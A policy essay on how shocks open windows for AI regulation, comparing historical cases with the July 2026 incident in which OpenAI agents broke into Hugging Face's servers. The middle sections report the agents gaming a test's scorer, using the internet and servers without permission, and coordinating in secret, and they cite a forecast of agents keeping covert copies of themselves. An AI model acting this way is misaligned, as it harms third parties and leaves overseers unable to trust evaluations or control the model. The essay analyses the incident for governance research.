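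The money may have had influence despite these defeats. A legislator who watched the attack on Bores may quietly drop a bill, which wouldn't show up in election results. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from federal records that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Observers told Sledge that the committees had realised how unpopular AI was. Spending on safe seats could also be a cheap way to earn the goodwill of the candidates who would win them.

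The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan, that businesses have the most influence on technical subjects that few voters follow. If the same is true of AI, the industry will find it harder to win a dispute over a data centre than a dispute over which models need independent testing.

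## What makes an event open a policy window

If businesses have the most influence on technical subjects that few voters follow, an accident can weaken that influence by putting one of those subjects in the news. But most accidents don't change any laws. Political scientists have three main theories of why some do, which differ on how long change takes and what its supporters can do to speed it up.

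### Three theories of sudden change

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy for his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. As Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains, he built on the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers exist separately and combine in unpredictable ways. Kingdon saw three such streams in government:

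- *Problems* are conditions that officials think they should do something about, perhaps because a statistic has worsened or a disaster has happened.
- *Policies* are proposals that specialists have already worked out and consider feasible.
- *Politics* includes the public mood, election results and who holds office.

A policy window opens when the three streams of problem, policy and politics come together, and someone then has to use it by attaching a proposal to the problem. Suppose that Congress is worried about AI 20% of the time, a workable bill exists 30% of the time, and the majority is willing to act 50% of the time. If these are independent, they coincide only 3% of the time. Keeping a bill ready at all times would raise that to 10%, even if Congress were no more worried or willing to act. In practice the streams influence one another, since a frightening event can also change the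 politics, but having a bill ready still helps. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that attention often moves to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch, and that most windows close before anyone has used them.

Kingdon counted disasters, powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences as focusing events. Thomas Birkland, also a political scientist, prefers a narrower definition in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019). He limits the term to events that are rare and harmful, affect a particular place or community, and become known to leaders and the public at the same time. He calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract. He usually looks for an event's effects over the next two years.

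Those effects depend heavily on whether organised groups are ready to use the event. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), which examines natural disasters and industrial accidents, found that groups often try to expand or contain an issue after an event. After American earthquakes, for example, a community of seismologists and engineers could press for research and better building standards. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, so Congress mostly discussed relief. Birkland's book *After Disaster* contrasts two accidents. The highly visible damage from the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident did less to change policy because its effects were intangible and the politics of nuclear power were already polarised.

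Birkland's work implies that supporters of a rule will try to pass it while people are alarmed, and opponents will try to delay it until the debate turns to costs, the third stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle. An opponent may therefore gain more from proposing a year of further study than from arguing that the danger is imaginary.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones looked at much longer periods in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). In their theory, punctuated equilibrium, Congress and the president can deal with only a few issues at once and leave the rest to small groups of specialists, officials and firms, who keep policy nearly constant. Such a group's control is most secure while outsiders see its subject as technical or beneficial, as most Americans saw nuclear power in the 1950s. Critics can break that control by changing the subject's image and taking the dispute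 elsewhere, such as to a court or a state legislature.

This theory predicts long periods of little change, followed by a burst that may look out of proportion to the event that triggered it. Years of failed bills are therefore weak evidence that the next bill will fail. The arrangement that follows can also last for decades, so lawmakers may find it hard to correct a rule they wrote in a hurry.

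### The political window and the technical window

All three theories concern the political window, the period in which a rule can pass. A rule also has a technical window, the period in which it would still help. For example, a law that requires companies to guard a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, does nothing about a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. For a rule to arrive before the technical window closes,

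time to recognise + time to agree + time to legislate < time left

Suppose recognising a danger takes 2 months, agreeing on a response takes 6, and passing and applying the rule takes 10, so the rule is in place after 18 months. If the technical window closes after 24 months, lawmakers have six months to spare, but if it closes after 15, they are three months late. The political window sets another deadline. If the public stays interested for only nine months after recognising the danger, its interest will fade before the remaining 16 months of work are done, even if the technical window is still open.

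Nobody knows how much time is left. If the technical window is equally likely to close at any point between 12 and 36 months from now, an 18-month process has a 75% chance of finishing in time. Cutting the process to 12 months would guarantee that it finishes in time. Any of the three steps could be shortened to save those six months, but agreement is often the easiest, because lawmakers can settle on a draft before an event occurs. Writing a threshold into law beforehand would save even more time.

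A rule can arrive in time and still be written for older systems. If capability doubles every D months, a rule written L months ago was written for systems 2^(−L/D) times as capable as today's. With a doubling time of four months, slightly faster than METR's estimate of 131 days, a 12-month-old rule was written for systems one-eighth as capable as today's. With a doubling time of seven months, it was written for systems about 30% as capable.

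This calculation treats capability as a single quantity, although an AI system can improve quickly at programming and slowly at everything else. Danger also need not rise in proportion to capability. A system eight times as capable may pose no new risk, while a small gain may let it defeat a safeguard. Capability could also stop doubling. Most importantly, some rules stay useful longer than others. A list of forbidden abilities soon becomes outdated, but a duty to have outsiders test every new model applies to whatever companies build next, provided the tests are updated as AI changes.

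### The case for waiting

Acting quickly also has drawbacks. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem now called Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not understand its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and users depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

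The first half of the dilemma is a good argument for waiting. An early rule may target the wrong danger, protect established firms or block a useful product, and a year of experience could prevent these mistakes. Whether to wait depends on what could happen during that year. Suppose a danger has a 20% chance of being real. If real, it would cause a loss of 100, which a rule costing 10 would prevent. Acting now costs 10. Waiting a year would show whether the danger is real, but if it is, there is a chance q that the rule would come too late. The expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × [10(1 − q) + 100q], or 2 + 18q, so waiting has the lower expected cost if q is below about 44%.

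If the possible loss is 1,000 instead of 100, waiting has a lower expected loss only when q is below 4%. Two people can therefore agree that AI probably won't cause a catastrophe and still disagree about whether to wait, because only one of them expects the technical window to stay open. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be irreversible has even less reason to wait.

Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct. Lawmakers can, for instance, require companies to report incidents or give a rule an expiry date. Incident reports also supply some of the knowledge that people were waiting for. But a rule mild enough to reverse easily may be too weak if the danger is near.

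### Eight criteria for a warning shot

Many people in AI governance expect a warning shot to settle the question of timing by frightening governments into action. In 2026 some advocates of halting frontier AI development examined that hope and proposed eight criteria for a successful warning shot:

1. *Likely.* Such an event could plausibly happen.
2. *Timely.* It comes early enough for people to prevent something worse.
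3. *Visceral.* It makes a strong impression.
4. *Sudden.* The harm comes at one recognisable moment, so people don't get used to it gradually.
5. *Unexpected.* It surprises people enough to make them reconsider what they believed.
6. *Attributed to AI.* People think AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
7. *Producing backlash.* It turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more AI.
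8. *Response available.* Someone with influence has a well-formed policy ready.

Even a very harmful event may not open a policy window if nobody can trace it to AI or if it makes governments want more AI. If someone used AI to design a virus and caused a pandemic, investigators might never establish where it came from, as they have not for COVID-19. Governments would also want AI to help develop vaccines. Military leaders who saw AI win a battle would probably buy more of it.

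Even a technically impressive cyberattack may not open a policy window, because the public may barely notice it. The 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's power grid made little impression outside the security profession. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, was less sophisticated and did no physical damage, but the public noticed it because it caused queues at petrol stations. After an AI-assisted attack, companies can also argue that defenders need AI as good as the attackers'.

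The advocates conclude that there may never be a warning shot that leads to an adequate response, so governments should not wait for one. They reach this conclusion partly because they expect so much from a single event. An event with an 80% chance of meeting each of eight independent criteria has only a 17% chance of meeting them all. But across five such events, the chance that at least one meets them all is about 60%. Their standard is also high because they want an event that leads to a halt. A more modest law, such as one on incident reports, might need a much smaller shock.

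Others who fear AI as much think that governments may act without any disaster. They argue that politicians could wait for a catastrophe in most earlier cases because their own lives were not at stake, but an AI that killed everyone would kill politicians too. Governments grasped the potential of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one. In this view, politicians are inattentive and poorly informed more than unconcerned, and a smaller incident could make them notice and understand the danger.

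The nuclear case supports only part of this argument. It shows that leaders can act on a danger they have never seen, but in this case they responded by building the weapon. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament but could not agree on the details. A leader who fears a rival's AI may likewise speed up development. Self-preservation also motivates only leaders who believe they are in danger, and President Trump called that idea a hoax.

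### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is a good test of these ideas because OpenAI itself called it a warning shot. The table draws mainly on OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | Nothing |
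| 5 July | OpenAI's security team responded to an outage that agents had caused | Nothing |
| 11–12 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reported the attack | An AI agent had broken in |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to its own agents | Nothing new |
| 21 July | OpenAI took responsibility | The agents had wanted the answers to a test |
| 5 August | OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference | The agents had coordinated in secret |
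| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators published separate reports | About 700 agents had taken part, and OpenAI had missed earlier signs |

OpenAI took almost eight weeks after the first sign to understand what its agents had done, because the people who led the July response did not know what colleagues had seen in May. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made the connection only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face already had. At a four-month doubling time, AI capability would have risen by more than a third in those weeks. A government that relies on a company to report an incident can't begin to respond until the company has understood it.

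The explanation of the models' behavior also changed. In its first statement, in July, OpenAI (2026) described models that went to extreme lengths to find a test's solutions. Five weeks later, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged messages. A legislator who read only the July statement would have pictured a model stealing the answers, rather than a large group of agents working out how to deceive the scorer.

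Two of these investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted anything important that it removed. They did not examine the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems or the company's handling of the incident, so the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of both.

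### Grading the incident

On the published evidence, the incident clearly met two of the eight criteria.

| Criterion | Met? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Yes | It happened |
| Timely | Uncertain | Nobody knows how long the technical window will stay open |
| Visceral | Mostly no | It injured nobody and interrupted no service that the public relies on |
| Sudden | Partly | The attack took a weekend, but the story came out over six weeks |
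| Unexpected | Yes | It surprised even specialists |
| Attributed to AI | Partly | OpenAI admitted that its agents did it, but people disagreed about the cause |
| Producing backlash | Uncertain | Concern was high, but polls can't tie it to the incident |
| Response available | Partly | Proposals existed, but no agreed bill |

The surprise is easiest to document. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, listed five things she had got badly wrong at the start, including the scale of the Hugging Face attack and the agents' willingness to sacrifice their own tasks for the group (Cotra, 2026, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). She considers the attack a major warning shot and perhaps the last clear one. These agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and she expects later ones to be better at hiding from people. She also thinks that within six months frontier agents will probably be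 able to keep a covert copy of themselves running inside an AI company.

If Cotra's personal forecast is right, the technical window may close before most legislatures could pass anything. One commenter asked why OpenAI had not run its tests on machines with no internet connection. Ordinary precautions like that might keep the window open longer than she fears, even if her account of what the agents tried to do is accurate.

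The Hugging Face attack was much less vivid than the Exxon Valdez spill. Birkland attributes part of the spill's influence to television pictures of oil in the Alaskan wilderness, whereas the attack left little to show except computer records. OpenAI said its customers' data and services were unaffected. The attack also fell short of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because specialists learned of it well before much of the public did. In focus groups that the polling firm Engagious ran after the disclosure, most participants had never heard of Hugging Face (*AI message testing August 2026*, 2026).

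Press coverage left the cause of the breach open to argument. In July Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent had not been trying to break things. In August Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on what OpenAI had failed to act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) told security professionals much the same. Birkland argues that large events become symbols, and that each side gives them the meaning that suits its goals.

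The argument that defenders need better AI appeared on the first day. In its July statement, OpenAI invited security teams to apply for access to its models, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender". Both companies had a commercial interest in wider access. It may still be the best protection against similar attacks, but the argument for it gives people a reason to respond to an AI accident by using more AI.

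Later polls were more favourable to regulation. When YouGov asked Britons how to prevent rogue AI, 64% said companies should be legally liable for the damage their systems cause, 61% supported stricter government rules on testing, and only 24% chose self-regulation. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times. In October, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, including majorities of both parties, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH). The July incident demonstrated the danger of hacking, so news of it could explain why more people saw a high risk of hacking than of extinction. But other hacking stories and the publicity around Coxon's resignation could have produced the same answers.

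Within about a week of OpenAI's admission, METR urged companies to log such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In Kingdon's terms, this added a proposal to the policy stream, though it was addressed to companies and was not a bill. The politics stream was less favourable, because by the time of the September poll the House of Representatives was in recess until November.

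### Whether hearing about an incident changes minds

Engagious tested how persuasive the story was by having participants turn a dial to show how they felt as they listened to a message. In the first round, the message criticised the people who run AI companies, which persuaded liberals fairly well and conservatives hardly at all. Before the second round, Engagious replaced the references to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack, and it reports a sizable persuasive effect. Many participants were horrified and stopped dismissing future dangers as implausible.

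This suggests that the incident failed to move many people mainly because they had not heard of it, and a campaign could change that. But the evidence is weak because focus groups are small, and Engagious rewrote its messages between rounds and sells advice on messaging. The horror participants felt during a session may also fade before they next vote.

A randomised experiment could separate the effect of an event from the effect of how it is described. Researchers would give one group no information, tell a second that AI agents had broken into a company, and tell a third the same facts but emphasise the company's poor security. They would then ask everyone whether they support specific rules, and ask again a month later. If support rose only in the second group, what people blame for the incident would matter more than the incident itself.

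Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a national survey that ran from 5 July to 1 August 2026, so some people answered before OpenAI's admission on 21 July and others after it. Comparing the two groups' views on regulation would show whether the news had an immediate effect, if the same kinds of people answered early and late. Researchers would have to check this first because the survey did not use a random sample.

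## How fast governments acted after earlier shocks

Theories of policy windows explain why a shock may lead to a law, but not how long the law takes, which earlier shocks can roughly indicate. The table shows each response time to the nearest month, counted from the day the news became public to the day officials signed or issued a rule.

| Event | First major binding response | Lag in months | Did a draft already exist? | Effect on the technology |
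|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombing of Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, 1 August 1946 | 12 | Yes, but Congress rejected it | Kept private firms out, while the government went on building weapons |
| Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | Space Act, 29 July 1958 | 10 | No | Sped it up |
| Sputnik | National Defense Education Act, 2 September 1958 | 11 | Partly, in earlier bills on school aid | Sped it up |
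| American news of thalidomide, 15 July 1962 | Drug amendments, 10 October 1962 | 3 | Yes | Restrained it |
| Scientists' call to pause some genetic experiments, 26 July 1974 | Federal research guidelines, 23 June 1976 | 23 | No | Restrained it, then relaxed the limits |
| Report of the ozone hole, 16 May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, signed 16 September 1987 and in force from 1 January 1989 | 28 to signature, 44 to entry into force | Partly, because talks had begun | Restrained it |
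| News of Dolly the cloned sheep, 23 February 1997 | Ban on federal funding for human cloning, 4 March 1997 | Under 1 | No | Restrained publicly funded work only |
| Sandy Hook shooting, 14 December 2012 | No federal law on background checks, but a New York gun law on 15 January 2013 | 1 in New York | Yes | Restrained gun sales in one state |

The lags depend on which event is counted as the start. Thalidomide's German maker had withdrawn the drug in November 1961, more than ten months before the American law. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer.

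### The bomb and the sedative

Lawyers at the War Department had drafted a bill on atomic energy by July 1945, before the public knew the bomb existed, but having a draft did not save much time. Congress, and eventually President Truman, rejected the Army's May-Johnson bill because it gave the military too much power, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. According to a Department of Energy history, many scientists at Oak Ridge, where the government had enriched uranium for the bomb, wanted to exchange research freely again now that the war was over.

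Senator Brien McMahon offered a substitute bill on 20 December 1945 that put civilians in charge. In *Letter to Senator McMahon*, Truman urged Congress to act "with utmost speed", but the Senate passed the bill only in June and the House on 20 July, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The new Atomic Energy Commission took over on 1 January 1947, five months after Truman signed the Act (Department of Energy's *August 1, 1946*). The bitter dispute was about who should control atomic energy. Hardly anyone wanted no law at all, because the Army was running the project on temporary wartime authority.

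The 1962 drug amendments passed much faster. Thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe malformations in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had declined to approve it. But the company seeking approval had already sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for trials, and at least 207 of the patients who took them were pregnant, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The FDA counts 17 American babies born with deformities.

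Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and his bill was losing momentum. In July 1962 he alerted the press to thalidomide to revive the bill. Congress had seemed ready to block reform or accept only mild measures (EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment*). But both houses passed the final version unanimously on 2 October, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later.

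The law only partly addressed what had gone wrong. It required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked, but thalidomide was an effective sedative. The problem was that it was unsafe, and the existing law had already allowed Kelsey to keep it off the market. FDA staff drafted new provisions to prevent a similar disaster. Kefauver used the alarm to pass part of a reform he already wanted, but his proposals on patents and prices did not survive.

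### Sputnik and the officials who shrugged

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Rear Admiral Rawson Bennett, whose office ran the American satellite project, Vanguard, went on television that evening and called Sputnik "a hunk of iron almost anybody could launch". Sherman Adams, President Eisenhower's closest aide, said he had no interest in "an outer space basketball game" (NASA's *From Sputnik I to TV-3*). On 9 October Eisenhower told reporters that the Soviets had put "one small ball in the air", according to another NASA history.

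Eisenhower had good reasons to be calm. Photographs he had seen from U-2 spy planes since 1956 showed that the Soviets were behind in long-range missiles, according to American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Off Sputnik*. Sputnik also flew over other countries without provoking a diplomatic protest, which set a useful precedent for the spy satellites he planned. But the photographs were secret, so he could only ask people to trust him. His officials had a failure to excuse, and they offered reassurance without evidence. Vice President Richard Nixon thought Adams's remark "disastrous in terms of public opinion".

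It is less clear how alarmed the public was by Sputnik. The social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed the surveys at a seminar a year later and concluded that any trauma had occurred in Washington, not among the general public. The seminar's record, *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958), gives some of the figures. In one poll, 13% thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was at least level. In Minnesota, 65% believed the country could launch its own satellite within 30 days, but it took almost four months. In Baltimore, only about 17% had a realistic idea of what a satellite was, and the enormous press coverage hardly changed that.

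Other evidence points to real fear. A Newsweek correspondent in Boston reported "massive indifference" the day after the Sputnik launch, but NASA describes an almost universal furor within a week. Gallup soon found that half of Americans thought the Soviets led in missiles. By early 1958, more than a third thought Soviet missiles could wipe out most American cities within hours. Eisenhower's approval rating fell from almost 80% in late 1956 to 50% in late 1957, although a recession and his decision to send troops to integrate a school in Little Rock, Arkansas, may also have contributed.

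Both accounts can be right, because many of the calmer answers were about a satellite and the more fearful ones were about missiles. The mood also had time to change. On 3 November the Soviets launched the much heavier Sputnik 2, with a dog on board. On 6 December a Vanguard rocket rose four feet and exploded in front of television cameras. Politicians and journalists kept warning that the country was in danger. Michael thought officials got their idea of public opinion from the newspapers. If so, alarm in Washington came before most of the alarm elsewhere and probably helped cause it.

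### How Democrats and the press used it

About two weeks after Sputnik's launch, Charles Brewton, a former Senate aide, visited George Reedy, an adviser to the Senate's Democratic leader, Lyndon Johnson. Reedy recalled in NASA's *Legislative Origins of the National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* (1998) that Brewton told him the issue could "clobber the Republicans", lead to tremendous advances and make Johnson president. Reedy wrote Johnson a long memorandum the next day. McDougall's *Shooting the Moon* quotes an aide's memorandum that promised to "blast the Republicans out of the water".

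Johnson opened hearings in November. The historian Roger Launius called them "theater" in Popular Science's *NASA Almost Never Existed*, and said they conveyed that Eisenhower had failed to do his job. Michigan's Democratic governor published a poem in which Uncle Sam slept while the president played golf. These attacks were not entirely fair, because the same Democratic Congress had ignored Eisenhower's public pleas and cut the defence budget by about $2 billion, according to TIME's *Defense*.

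The press was at least as loud. Newsweek threw away 1.3 million printed covers about new cars and put Sputnik on the front instead. Life published "The Case for Being Panicky". Within two weeks, the US Information Agency found, in a report reproduced by NASA, that "near-hysteria" in the United States was making friendly countries more worried.

Sputnik did not divide the parties as COVID-19 later did, and Republicans as well as Democrats criticised the Eisenhower administration. Johnson and Senator Richard Russell kept the investigation away from Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat they considered too partisan, and worked with a senior Republican, Styles Bridges. Willis Shapley, then an official in Eisenhower's budget office, said he never heard anyone treat it as a partisan matter. He and the other participants were speaking 35 years later about a law they were proud of, so they may have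 forgotten some quarrels. But politicians could blame Eisenhower for the delay and still agree with his party that the country needed better rockets.

### Why Sputnik produced a race

On the night of the launch, Bennett said that the United States had never regarded its satellite programme as a "race with the Russians", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Made-in-U.S.S.R. 'Moon' Circles Earth; Space Era Advent Jolts Washington*. Most politicians and journalists soon saw it as one, and because they defined the problem as being behind a rival, the obvious remedy was to go faster. The outcry in the American press also convinced the Soviets to go ahead with Sputnik 2, according to Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race*, and Sputnik 2 then increased the pressure on Eisenhower.

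Organisations that could build rockets were ready to expand, and no organisation of similar size stood to gain from slower rocket development. Wernher von Braun, who led the Army's rocket engineers, had said they could launch a satellite in 60 days. They launched one on 31 January 1958, 84 days after the Army received its orders. The government's aviation research agency, which later became the core of NASA, was already spending about a quarter of its budget on space.

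Eisenhower ordered a space bill on 5 March 1958, five months after the Sputnik launch. His budget office had it ready in three weeks, and Congress received it on 2 April (NASA). Drafting and passing the Space Act took less than five months. Gerald Siegel, a Senate aide, believed it would not have passed in 1958 without Lyndon Johnson. Guyford Stever, a scientist who advised the Air Force, agreed that Johnson had sped it up but thought satellites were inevitable once countries had ballistic missiles.

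The education law came from people who had wanted federal money for schools long before Sputnik. The Senate had repeatedly passed such bills, but the House had killed them. Opponents feared federal control of local schools, and arguments about race and religion split the supporters. Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of the Senate's education committee, saw that Sputnik would let supporters present the same aid as a defence measure. In the Senate Historical Office's *The National Defense Education Act* (1983), he said the title he had invented for the law was "God-awful" but hard to attack.

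His colleagues had a bill by January. As Congress prepared to adjourn in the summer of 1958, TIME's *Education* reported that public demand for better schooling had sunk to "a whisper" and that both chambers' bills were stuck in committee. In the House, the bill's managers drew the opposition into a fight over scholarships and deliberately lost it, after which the rest of the bill passed easily. Eisenhower signed the Act on 2 September, according to the National Archives' *Act of September 2, 1958* (1958). The bill would probably have failed if its supporters had needed another year to write it.

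The fear behind the race was partly mistaken. Reedy remembered leaving one hearing with the impression that the Soviets had at least twelve times as many missiles as the Americans. That estimate was based on the false assumption that Soviet factories were making as many missiles as they could. In 1961 satellite photographs confirmed that the United States had been ahead. Reedy later wondered whether the space programme had gone "a little too fast".

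### Restraint before anyone proved harm

Governments also restricted two technologies before anyone had shown that they had hurt people. In both cases, scientists had started the work years earlier.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes for antibiotic resistance into bacteria that did not already have them. Researchers largely complied. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety precautions for experiments that might be more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into guidelines in June 1976.

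The guidelines bound researchers who took NIH money, but not private companies. Congress considered broader laws in the following years but passed none. The pause was probably easier to arrange than a pause in a commercial field would be, because few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on the same funder, and nobody yet had a product to sell. When the feared accidents did not happen, the NIH relaxed the rules.

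Governments were already negotiating how to protect the ozone layer when they learned of the ozone hole. In March 1985 they adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to protect the layer but set no limits on CFCs, and they agreed to keep working towards limits. Two months later, British scientists reported that the layer over Antarctica was thinning sharply each spring.

The discovery of the ozone hole alarmed the public, but scientists had not yet established what caused the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that negotiators had relied on the older theory about CFCs and not on the hole. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986 and expected to develop substitutes. In 1987, governments agreed to freeze the use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. The hole therefore contributed less to the treaty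 than its place in the table suggests.

### A fast order and a failed vote

Dolly, a sheep born in Scotland, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Nine days after a newspaper broke the story, President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning human beings. He could act so quickly because he already had authority over how federal agencies spent their research money. He didn't have that authority over privately funded laboratories, so he asked them for a voluntary moratorium.

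Most members of Congress wanted to outlaw cloning a baby. Some also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research, while others wanted to protect that research, and each side preferred no law to the other's version. The House passed a ban on both kinds of cloning in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate passed neither bill.

A gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The attack was sudden and horrifying, the public learned of it immediately, and polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers. On 17 April 2013, a proposal by a Democratic and a Republican senator to extend the checks to sales at gun shows and online got 54 votes in the Senate, short of the 60 it needed.

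The senators who voted no had reason to think that opponents of gun control would remember the vote longer than supporters would, an example of how salience differs from agreement. It also mattered that every state has two senators regardless of population. In New York, the governor and legislative leaders agreed on a bill, and it passed in 32 days. Congress did not pass a significant gun law until June 2022, a month after another school shooting, in Uvalde, Texas, and that law still did not require background checks on every sale.

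### Testing the pattern

Advocates would be sensible to keep a bill ready and find a powerful legislator to sponsor it, as the thalidomide and education act cases suggest, but the table does not show that a ready draft makes a response fast. Of the five national responses that came within a year, two had complete drafts beforehand, and Congress discarded one of those drafts. Drafts also existed at the time of Sandy Hook. Members of Congress introduce more than 10,000 bills in a typical two-year term, so some relevant proposal will already exist when almost any shock occurs.

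The cases differ more clearly in what would have happened without a law. After Hiroshima, the Army could not run atomic energy on wartime powers forever. After Sputnik, hardly any politician wanted to defend doing nothing. In the disputes over cloning and guns, a group large enough to block a bill preferred the status quo. This explanation risks being circular, because the best evidence that nobody powerful preferred the status quo is often that the law passed. To avoid this, a researcher would have to record each group's position before the vote.

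The list is also biased because it consists of shocks that people remember, often for the laws that followed. Suppose that 100 shocks occur, a draft law already exists for 80 of them, and 8 lead to a law within a year. Even if all 8 had a draft, only 10% of the shocks with a draft would have led to a law in that time. A fairer test would first list every event of one kind, such as all serious drug accidents over 30 years, and then check which led to new rules.

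Seven shocks are too few to separate the effects of a ready bill, a skilled sponsor and weak opposition, especially when several of these occurred together. Six of the seven responses were also American. The cases give even less guidance on restraining a private industry, because only one national statute in the table did so within a year, and it followed injuries to thousands of children. The two laws after Sputnik mainly created programmes and authorised spending, which usually meets less opposition.

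In most of these cases, the technology hardly changed while lawmakers worked. The chemistry of thalidomide did not change between July and October 1962, nor did that of CFCs between 1985 and 1987. In July 1946, as Congress finished the Atomic Energy Act, the United States tested bombs of the same basic design as the one it had dropped on Nagasaki. Rockets improved during the debate over the Space Act, but this could not make the law obsolete because the law was meant to improve them further.

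If the AI time horizons that METR measures keep doubling every 131 days, they would grow about 1.6-fold in the time the drug amendments took, nearly fivefold in the time the Space Act took, and about ninetyfold in the time between the report of the ozone hole and the signing of the Montreal Protocol.

A slow agreement can still keep up if it is easy to revise. The Montreal Protocol requires regular scientific reviews and lets its members tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without every country ratifying the change. In 1990, three years after agreeing to halve the main CFCs, members used this procedure to commit to phasing them out.

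## AI policy from ChatGPT to the end of 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free public website on 30 November 2022. Most people had to trust specialists that the ozone hole and the first Soviet bomb existed, but anyone could type a question into ChatGPT and judge the answer. Its release is therefore a useful test of how governments respond to a capability that people can try for themselves.

### Who reacted

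Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, treat ChatGPT's release as a focusing event, although a planned product launch would not meet Birkland's narrower definition. They collected 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT that 1.6 million users had posted by 1 February 2023. They used a language model to label each tweet as positive, neutral or negative, and to infer users' countries and occupations from their profiles where possible. The tone labels were correct for 87% of the tweets in a sample the researchers checked.

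About half of the tweets were neutral, 31% were positive and about 18% were negative. Computer programmers posted the most, followed by managers and graphic designers. People whose jobs required programming tended to start posting early. Those whose jobs required more writing started later and were less likely to be positive. Many of them reacted angrily on 10 December, after a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools. Writers, editors and art directors objected that this was unethical and would devalue creative work.

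The conversation grew less positive over the nine weeks. Rauchfleisch and colleagues conclude that this was mainly because sceptics joined later, not because early enthusiasts changed their minds. They have good evidence that later arrivals were more sceptical, but they analysed each user's average tone, which can't show whether individual enthusiasts became less positive. Differences between countries partly offset the decline, because users in individualistic countries such as Sweden and the Netherlands joined early and were more negative.

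People who join the debate about AI can affect policy even if nobody changes their mind, especially if they are organised, as writers were. The Writers Guild of America went on strike in May 2023, and that September it won a contract that limited how film studios could use AI. The limits did not require a new law, and they did not concern testing the most capable models.

### Opinion before and after

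The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey polled Americans before and after ChatGPT's release. Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* describes a sample of 1,232 adults in late 2021 and a new sample of 1,169 in spring 2023. Support for banning the development of sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel, rose from 58% in the first sample to 62% in the second. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that it reached 66% in late 2024.

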